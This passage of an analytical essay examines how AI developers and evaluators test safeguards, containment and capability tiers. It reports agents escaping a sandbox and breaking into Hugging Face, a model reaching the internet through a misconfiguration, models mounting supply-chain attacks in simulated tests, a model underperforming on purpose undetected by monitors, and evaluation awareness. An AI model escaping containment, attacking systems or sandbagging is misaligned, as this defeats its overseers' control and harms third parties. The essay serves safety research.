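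After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, and reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. If concern remains, investigative agents read the whole transcript and decide whether to call a person.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today reported that in this replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. If the replayed alert had received that priority and staff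 had followed the procedure, they would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape.

Replays have weaknesses as tests. The people who built the monitoring knew what had happened in July, so catching the escape in a replay is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an incident they hadn't seen. The recorded agents also could not react to the monitoring. And a system that raised alarms constantly would have caught the escape too, so the result means little without the false alarm rate on ordinary work.

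An unstaged incident in September provides better evidence on some of these points. During training, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The monitoring worked, but it caught the model only after containment had failed.

### Containment tests by the developer's own models

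A developer can also test containment before anything escapes by having its strongest models attack it. In August, OpenAI was investing in automated attacks that its own models would run continuously against the boundaries of its research systems. It had designed the network controls so that breaking one component would not be enough to reach the internet, which is a specific claim the attacking models can try to disprove.

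Someone who opposes further capability measurement may find this test the most attractive, because the attackers improve along with the models. Nobody needs to measure the model's hacking ability, because the model uses whatever ability it has in the attack.

The test depends on the attacking model doing its best. Models can deliberately underperform on evaluations when instructed to, and OpenAI found that Astra could do so undetected by its monitors. Developers could partly check for this by planting weaknesses and seeing whether the model reports them. Scale is another problem, because a model that finds no way out during a week of tests may find one during months of ordinary use, when many more copies are running.

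### Opposite verdicts on the same model

On OpenAI's tests, Astra looks much safer than Sol. AISI tested the same two models before Astra's release and got the opposite ranking. It simulated a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI wanted to see whether the model would mount a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, as Help Net Security reported, while the older GPT-5.5 never did.

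| Test | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cyber requests refused (OpenAI) | Model alone, with prompts written to defeat earlier models | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts on a decoy (OpenAI) | Cyber safeguards off, very hard tasks, two planted services | 56% | 0% |
| Supply-chain attack completed (Help Net Security, on AISI's test) | Cyber classifiers off, simulated internet with outside targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

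Neither the decoy test nor AISI's test used classifiers, so classifiers do not explain why their results disagree. The tests differed in the opportunities they gave the models. OpenAI tempted them with part of the test's own infrastructure, while AISI offered them a whole simulated internet. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, which may have taught Astra to leave test infrastructure alone without teaching it to leave everything else alone.

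Instructions also made a large difference. In an earlier set of AISI's results, given in Astra's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The lower rate might matter more to a company that always gives its agents explicit limits, but the higher one is more relevant if staff write hurried instructions.

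The scoring also differed. OpenAI counted attempts on the decoy, whereas AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, which require ability as well as an attempt. Sol's lower figure could therefore partly reflect lower ability, although AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often. To separate ability from propensity to attack, evaluators would need to measure capability by testing how often each model succeeds when it has permission to attack.

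Astra may also have suspected that it was in a test. A model that suspects this might behave well around a decoy because it expects someone to be watching, and behave badly on a simulated internet because it believes nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's result would then be too favourable and AISI's too unfavourable. AISI called awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence either way.

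None of the three results in the table shows how well Astra's full set of safeguards works. OpenAI's standard protections are supposed to block the behaviour that AISI saw. According to CyberScoop, the institute had already acknowledged that its own July incident involved open internet access and disabled classifiers, which do not match the conditions under which the public uses these models. The programmer and blogger Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions.

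But developers do run their models with safeguards off, as OpenAI did in July, so AISI's result is useful evidence about internal evaluations, even if it greatly overstates the risk from an ordinary customer's session. OpenAI can be right that it could safely release Astra, and AISI can also be right that Astra was more prone to unsanctioned attacks.

### What a bypass is worth

Direct tests measure how well particular safeguards do against particular testers. AISI's seven-hour figure is for experts, and would be different for a novice or a well-funded team with its own attacker models. Release schedules also limit how long outside testers have. Apollo had three days with Astra, while a criminal group could spend months on it.

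A more serious gap is that the time needed to find a bypass doesn't measure what the attacker gains. AISI's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so an attacker who finds one gets more or less the model's full capability. To measure that capability, evaluators have to test the model with its safeguards off, which direct testing was meant to make unnecessary.

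The value can change quickly, as AISI's results on a simulated company network called Zero Energy show. AISI hardened the network and did not plant a route for an attack. With safeguards off, Sol failed in every run, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

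Suppose experts needed seven hours to bypass the safeguards on each of these models. A direct test would give the same result for all three. Yet bypassing Sol's safeguards would have been useless to someone attacking this network alone. Bypassing GPT-6.2 Astra's would have been more useful than bypassing GPT-6 Astra's, because the attack had become faster and cheaper. OpenAI placed both Astra models above Critical, so the capability threshold would not distinguish between them either.

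These numbers don't directly measure how the models would perform in real attacks. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside firm Irregular.

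An early alert is also less useful against faster agents. In the replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in because the recorded agents took that long. If newer agents were faster by the same factor as GPT-6.2 Astra was on Zero Energy, 30 hours would shrink to about 11, which would still be ample. Agents ten times as fast as those in July would leave three hours. This is only a rough illustration because the tasks differ, but replaying the old recording would never reveal the shorter warning time.

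### Results that expire

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage of the system card in which OpenAI reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says it adjusted how the new model handles high-risk requests. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated, so a clean result on a decoy test would be less reassuring than it was for the earlier model.

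SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a layer of protection that largely disappeared between two models in the same series. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, whereas the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so customers would still have had protection.

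If a good result can lapse within eleven weeks, it is little help in planning for a future model, and some safeguards take a long time to build. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its large frontier training run until 28 August while it put new security requirements in place. A developer needs such protections before it trains the next model, so it cannot test them against that model first.

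Capability trends could help with part of this planning. They might show that the next model will need only hours for an attack that takes the current one days, so staff will have to respond faster. They probably could not predict the next model's refusal rate, because capability and robustness were only weakly related in AISI's data.

### Retesting at every release

A supporter of direct testing can accept that results go out of date and reply that the developer should test again. SecureBio's work suggests that this is practical. It received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. After SecureBio reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. The whole process took less than three weeks, while the laboratory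 work alone in the uplift trial by Hong and colleagues took eight.

Much of the retesting can also be automated. For Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, then ran new attacks with its latest attacker models (*Safety overview*, 2026). Repeating old attacks takes little effort and catches safeguards that have weakened. Testers need new attacks too, because a model could learn to resist a fixed list.

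SecureBio's finding is also a reason to prefer direct tests. SecureBio saw mixed changes in biological capability between the models and no distinct jump, so someone who looked only at capability would have had little reason to expect that the model's refusals had largely disappeared. Direct testing is less speculative too. Testers can observe whether a model refuses or an agent escapes, but to convert a capability score into a probability of harm they need assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

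The reply is convincing about the condition of the safeguards, provided testing starts early enough. A test just before public release would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal work. OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use it. The company also monitors training runs from the start.

After retesting, a developer still has to decide how much protection is enough. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to bypass might be enough for a model that cannot break into a hardened network, but far too weak for one that can do it for $168. The developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of what the model can do without safeguards. It can get this without a complete scale of capability by running the old and new models on the same few difficult tasks, with safeguards off and in secure conditions. The results would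 show whether the required number of hours should go up.

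## Defining the tier above the one already crossed

Running an old and a new model on the same hard tasks can show that safeguards need to improve, but only once the new model exists. Since some safeguards take years to build, developers and lawmakers want to decide in advance where the next tier begins and what it will require. They can describe the next level, such as the ability to replace a rare kind of specialist, and check whether each model has reached it. Or they can measure capability on a scale and set the next boundary some distance above the last one. The largest developers have mostly described levels, and the best-known attempt to set a boundary by distance did not last long.

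### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It noted that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels would cover systems that nobody had yet built. Anthropic thought that a full set of definitions written in 2023 would almost certainly not last, so it promised to define each level as it approached the one below. It would define the evaluations for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and those for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model.

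Anthropic's promise covered tests for the next level as well as descriptions of it. If Anthropic had kept it, evaluators would always have had those tests ready when a model crossed a threshold, and no model could have been in a tier with none defined above it. The policy also required evaluators to look for warning signs of ASL-4 while ASL-3 models were still in training.

The early policy also used a measured distance, but below the threshold. Evaluators were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in scaling between current models and the threshold. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy updates page that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the number in October 2024 but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.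 If evaluators could not reliably measure the distance up to a threshold, they will probably find it at least as hard to measure the distance beyond it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It said the commitment would add needless complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it moved to a new set of safeguards.

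The 2023 scheme worked best if dangerous abilities rose together, so that a model at ASL-3 in biology would be at about the same level in everything else. By 2025, the policy set different requirements for different abilities. A model that could automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would need ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals, while one that could help novices build weapons would need ASL-3 security and ASL-3 deployment safeguards. As a result, "the ASL-4 evaluations" no longer referred to one obvious set of tests.

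In biology, the withdrawal changed less than it might seem, because the same revision described a next level, the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined this as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Whenever a model needed ASL-3 protections, or Anthropic could not rule out that it did, Anthropic also had to carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

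Evaluators therefore still had to measure capability above the threshold that a model had crossed, but only to check that the model was far enough below the higher threshold. In the notation used earlier, with the lower threshold at *T*, the higher one at *U* and the model at *c*, they had to check that *U* − *c* was large enough but did not need to know *c* − *T*.

The policy was much vaguer about how Anthropic would respond. Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, but for a time it tested for that threshold without having decided what those safeguards would be. It committed to defining them before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold.

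### Arguments instead of lists of controls

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it better understood what more capable models would be like. But the thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results came in.

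The safeguards were also a problem. Anthropic cited a RAND report on the security of model weights, according to which the SL5 standard, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

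The July 2026 version sets out what a developer should be able to argue at each threshold and which attackers the argument must cover. Anthropic had come to see lists of controls for future models as too rigid. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unless other developers do.

This change gives measurement a larger role. If a tier is a list of controls, evaluators need to know only which tier the model is in. But if the developer has to argue that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, it has to consider how much the model would help them when a control fails, which depends on where in the tier the model is.

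The drawback is that an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a list. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge whether each argument is adequate.

Anthropic has also adopted some requirements that depend on comparing models. It must publish a new risk analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It had earlier made a similar commitment about sabotage by the model itself, promising a sabotage risk report for every frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. It did so because, by early 2026, it could no longer confidently rule out, without more subjective judgement than it liked, that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research.

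Evaluators can apply these rules without locating a threshold, which makes the rules useful when a threshold is ambiguous. But evaluators must still tell two strong models apart and decide what counts as "significantly" or "clearly" better.

### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons and the higher one concerns new ones.

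| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons |
| Attackers to guard against | Individuals and relatively small teams | Well-resourced, well-staffed teams |
| Recommended security for weights | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Roughly RAND's SL4, one level below SL5 |
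| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat |

The thresholds describe different abilities, so a model could keep improving at one without getting much closer to the other. Suppose a model becomes extremely good at coaching novices through published laboratory protocols. Its measured uplift for novices would rise a lot, but it might still be of little use to a team of recent PhDs who already know those protocols and need help designing a new pathogen. Even a precise measurement of how far the model exceeds the lower threshold could be nearly useless for judging how close it is to the higher one. This is a reason to define the higher threshold by describing the abilities it involves instead of placing it at some distance above the lower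 one.

Anthropic has changed how it describes the higher threshold. Under the 2025 policy, evaluators had to ask how much the model would help a whole team. Now they have to ask whether it could stand in for one world-leading specialist the team lacks. They compare this with what such a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as capable models become widely available. Anthropic last revised the threshold on 26 May 2026, explaining in its changelog that it wanted the threshold to match more closely the threat it was worried about.

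The current description is easier to picture than the old one, but it may not be easier to test. The most direct trial would compare teams that have the model with teams that include one of the specialists, on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous work. If there were 200 such specialists in the world, a trial with 20 teams in the comparison group would need a tenth of them. In practice, evaluators will have to rely on smaller tasks and the opinions of a few experts.

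### Models between the two thresholds

In its system cards for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic placed both models above the lower threshold and below the higher one. The second finding needs more evidence than the first. Anthropic already had protections for models above the lower threshold, so it would lose little by wrongly placing a model there. Wrongly placing a model below the higher threshold would be much more serious, because well-resourced attackers might then face safeguards designed mainly to stop novices.

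Uplift trials can support the finding about the higher threshold only indirectly. In Anthropic's virology trial, nobody using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a complete protocol for reconstructing a known virus. If people cannot do that with its help, the model probably cannot replace a world expert in designing new viruses.

This inference assumes that reconstructing a known virus is easier for a model than designing a new one, but a model might be poor at laboratory protocols and very good at biological design. The inference also holds only while people using the model fail to complete the protocol. Once they can complete it reliably, evaluators will need tasks that test novel design to show that the model is still below the higher threshold.

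Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May, only weeks before it judged that Mythos 5 was below it. It may have had good reasons, and a better description is worth adopting even shortly before a release. But outsiders cannot tell from that judgment whether the model would also have been below the old threshold. Anthropic could remove this doubt by reporting the result under both definitions whenever it changes a threshold.

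The finding also doesn't show how much closer Opus 5.5 is to the higher threshold than Mythos 5 was, or whether it is closer at all. That would be one of the most useful things to know for someone who has to decide when to start building stronger security.

### OpenAI's top level

OpenAI has fewer levels, and one of its models has already reached the highest. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's scale to two levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

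A model can count as Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. The first is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, an ability OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra. The second, as OpenAI described it, is by being able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The framework has no level above Critical.

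Stopping at two levels makes some sense. The levels differ in when safeguards must be ready, and a third level could not require them any earlier because there is no stage before development. But Critical models can still need different amounts of protection. The level covers both a model that can break into many well-protected systems and one that can break into nearly all of them in an hour.

OpenAI has since released several other models at the same level. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, including Sol, the cheaper one for everyday work. OpenAI also gave this rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

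GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra are both rated Critical, but they differ in hacking ability. On ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and Astra 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had rated High, scored 32.1%. The gap between the two Critical models is more than half as large as the gap between Astra and the High model, although a benchmark score is not a measure of risk.

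OpenAI also applies different safeguards to different models. It offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists further safeguards for that model, including continuous monitoring for misaligned behaviour, special oversight of work on critical infrastructure, and limiting the use of high-risk tools to approved network addresses. According to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), OpenAI added filters for some cybersecurity requests with GPT-6.2 Astra because the model had improved considerably in internal tests at finding and exploiting flaws.

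GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor was already rated Critical, so OpenAI could not have learned from the rating that anything had changed. The company noticed the improvement because it kept testing, and it responded with stronger safeguards. In effect, it drew a boundary inside the Critical tier. OpenAI has not published a rule for how large an improvement calls for new filters, so outsiders cannot check whether it would do the same next time.

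In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version does not seem to have appeared by November, when OpenAI released the two GPT-6.2 models with ratings that still used the old labels. Both were rated High in biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra became the company's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement.

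For now, OpenAI deals with models in the top tier case by case. The day after the release, it described a safety review that each model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it has. OpenAI also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So a company can respond to a more capable model without a higher level in its framework, but a higher level would commit it to a response before it knew how much it would lose by delaying.

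### Google DeepMind and the European rule

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has one level each for help with CBRN weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It describes no further level in any of these areas for a model that has already reached the first.

Google DeepMind defines two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower level if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher level if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI, at a similar cost. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for the weights of models at the higher level, so the two levels correspond to different responses.

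The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires developers that sign the code to define measurable capability tiers for each serious risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This requirement applies even if a developer has no new response in mind. For some risks, developers can define tiers by other criteria instead, but not for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

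Developers also have to apply the tiers with a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. A developer therefore could not assume that a model just short of the next tier is safely below it.

The code requires a next tier, a way to measure whether a model has reached it, and a safety margin below it. It does not require anyone to measure how far a model is above the tier it has already reached. Whenever a model enters the highest tier, the developer has to define another one above it, but the code does not specify how close that tier has to be. A developer could set it so high that no model would reach it for many years. The safety margin would then be easy to satisfy, but the tier would be of little use. The main protection against this is that the developer has to justify its tiers and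 explain how they keep the risk acceptable.

On its own, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not meet this rule for Astra, because it has no cybersecurity level above the one Astra has reached. This doesn't mean OpenAI is breaking the code, because it covers its European duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

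### Where the next boundary should fall

A developer can reduce evaluators' work by adding a tier only where the required response changes. If it defined a new tier every time its models improved, evaluators would put a lot of effort into sorting models into tiers with the same requirements.

Suppose again that people make 100 serious attempts a year and that the accepted level is 0.05 successful attacks a year. If the model's uplift is *u* and the safeguards fail at a rate *f*, the residual risk is acceptable as long as 100 × *f* × *u* ≤ 0.05. The highest acceptable failure rate is therefore 0.0005/*u*. This rate falls smoothly as uplift rises, so the formula alone does not determine where a new tier should begin.

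But developers cannot choose any failure rate they like. They have a limited number of safeguards to choose from, and each of these is sufficient up to a certain point. With invented failure rates, the choice might look like this:

| Safeguards | Failure rate | Highest uplift for which they are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 10% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Classifiers and human review | 2% | 2.5 percentage points |
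| Access for vetted customers only | 0.5% | 10 percentage points |

The developer should start a new tier at 0.5 points and another at 2.5. Models with uplifts of 0.6 and 2.4 points would then need the same safeguards, even though they would be very different. A rough estimate would therefore be enough for a model near the middle of the tier, but evaluators would need a more precise one near 2.5 points, where a small error could lead to the wrong safeguards.

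On this view, Anthropic was right that capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and the boundaries between levels come from the safeguards. If a better form of human review failed only 1% of the time, it would be enough up to 5 points, and the boundary would move from 2.5 to 5 even if no model changed. Boundaries can also come from a change in the likely attackers, since protecting weights against a well-resourced team takes different security from protecting them against an opportunistic thief.

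Anthropic has removed a tier for this reason. Its 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, it decided that abilities at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. The boundary was still useful because crossing it triggered this extra work, even if the required safeguards stayed the same.

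Under the principle, the higher of Anthropic's two biological thresholds is clearly justified in the recommendations to the industry, because developers would have to resist much stronger attackers and improve their security to roughly SL4. Anthropic's own plan changes less, since the company commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more uses, but not to SL4. If Anthropic did only that minimum, misjudging whether a model had crossed the higher threshold would affect its safeguards less than the recommendations suggest.

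A numerical threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI is progressing at twice its normal rate. In April 2026, the company clarified that this meant progress in model capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it revised the threshold again to address cases in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. It admitted that the threshold had been hard to measure, and suggested that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

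A described level can be enough for sorting models into tiers, but it is less useful for planning. Suppose that uplift doubles every eight months, another invented figure. It would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 points in about 19 months. If a system for vetting customers took two years to build, the developer would have to start about five months before its models reached 0.5 points to finish in time. To know when to start, it would have to measure its models repeatedly on one scale and see how fast they were approaching the next boundary. If the vetting system took only a month to build, the developer could wait until a model came close. Measuring the distance to the next tier is therefore most useful where safeguards are slow to build, as with security against state hackers.

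### Responses that nobody has planned

Developers who add a tier only where their response would change are assuming that they know what responses are available. But the most useful response to a more capable model might be one that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can set a tier for it in advance. If evaluators measure only what the existing tiers require, they might also miss the evidence that would have led someone to think of it.

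Events at OpenAI lend this objection some support. OpenAI created its framework in 2023 to track how capabilities were progressing and guide what the company should do as they emerged. Yet it restructured its research systems and came to favour training frontier models without live internet access because its models had broken into Hugging Face, not as a planned step from one level to the next. The filters for GPT-6.2 Astra also came from measurements that no higher level required.

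Anthropic's move from lists to arguments resolves part of the objection. A developer that has to show that certain attackers will not become more dangerous can use any safeguard that works, including one that did not exist when Anthropic wrote the policy. But the policy still specifies in advance which threats the arguments must cover, so a danger outside those categories would not have a threshold.

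This objection could justify testing everything indefinitely, because almost any measurement might turn out to be useful for some response that nobody has imagined. Evaluators have limited time, and testing dangerous abilities with safeguards off carries its own risks. The chance of an unforeseen response is a better reason to keep running a few quick tests than to develop an elaborate new series.

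Developers have already used a compromise for dangers they don't yet understand well, which is to name the ability and study it before setting a threshold. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed abilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which it could not yet set a threshold. The only one listed was the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks, which Anthropic committed to keep assessing so that a later version of the policy could set a threshold and safeguards. OpenAI's research categories were similar. They included models' ability to undermine safeguards and to underperform on purpose. OpenAI was still developing evaluations for these categories and had not assigned them to High or Critical.

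OpenAI could treat cybersecurity above Critical in the same way, by repeating a fixed set of tests on each new model and publishing the results before it knows what a higher level should require. When it came to define that level, it would have a record of how quickly the models were improving. But putting a capability on a watch list does not oblige a developer to do anything, and a company with a product to release could go on watching for a long time. The European code's requirement for an unreached tier is therefore useful even when nobody is sure where that tier should begin.

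## Safety arguments that rest on oversight and containment

A developer has to argue that its model is safe enough to train or use, whatever tier the model is in. If the model is weak, the developer can point to what it is unable to do. The argument for a model that could cause severe harm has to rely on the people, monitors and barriers around the model, or on the model's good behaviour. These arguments depend on capability in different ways.

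### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted safety arguments into four kinds in *Safety Cases*, a broader work that preceded the safety case against misuse. They expected developers to rely on each kind in turn as AI systems became more powerful.

To support an inability argument, a red team identifies plans that the model or its users might follow to cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped them, and designs tasks that the model would have to complete as part of those plans. Evaluators train the model on those tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it could not carry out the plans.

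In a control-style argument, the developer claims only that the model could not cause a catastrophe while certain restrictions are in place. For example, a model might be able to develop a weapon of mass destruction with free access to the internet, but monitoring would stop it. The developer has to assume that some models or users will try the best strategy available.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it won't because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, people rely on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe.

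| Argument | Where capability enters | What ends the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the harm in any realistic setting | The model gains the ability |
| Control-style | The model cannot do the harm under the restrictions | The model becomes able to get past the restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | The model may need to lack abilities that would let it fake good behaviour | Good behaviour in tests no longer predicts behaviour in use |
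| Deference | The advisers judge safety at least as well as people do | The advisers prove unreliable or dishonest |

A control-style argument contains an inability argument about a harder task, defeating oversight. As before, let *c* be the model's ability to cause the harm and *T* the capability threshold. An inability argument about causing the harm fails once *c* reaches *T*. A control-style argument can still hold when *c* is far above *T*, as long as the model's ability to defeat its oversight, *e*, stays below the level *L* that the oversight can handle. The developer therefore needs an upper bound on *e*.

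Upper bounds on a model's capability are harder to establish than lower bounds, because one escape proves that a model can escape, while a hundred failed attempts might only mean that the evaluators missed the right approach. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to struggle to show that their red team was about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. In a control-style argument, the attacker may be the model itself, so the red team may have to anticipate a system that plans better than they do.

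Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. One of the highest-rated arguments was externalised reasoning, which relies on the model doing its important thinking in text that overseers can read.

### How Anthropic's case has changed

Anthropic's policy on misaligned AI systems allows for a similar progression. It concerns sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic expects this risk to apply mostly to models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because such a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence the company uses to assess their safety.

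Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument may be fairly simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine some of the following:

- compartmentalisation, restrictions and code review, which leave models few opportunities for sabotage
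- capability assessments showing that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally have to go unnoticed
- monitoring or restriction of what the models do inside the company
- evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users

The capability assessments in this list differ from those in the simpler argument because evaluators need to test more than the model to establish whether anyone would notice sabotage. That depends on who is checking as well as on the model's skill.

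Anthropic's risk assessments give some idea of how firmly it claims such limits. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the models the company had deployed by that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic came to nearly the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Its case still relied partly on a claim of inability, that the model was not reliable enough at complex tasks.

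METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed with its conclusion, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability. This is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a developer won't have it when deciding whether to release the next one.

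In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated and so could not support an upper bound on that ability.

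The misalignment rating reflects the models' abilities, their propensities and Anthropic's monitoring, so the change does not show how much the bound on ability has weakened. Anthropic still considers the risk low, but it can apparently base less of that judgement on what its models cannot do.

The developer also has to know that its controls are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the same Risk Report, Anthropic processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without those filters. The filters guard against misuse, but a similar gap in the monitoring of a misaligned model would undermine a control-style argument, no matter how weak the model was.

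### Oversight as a contest

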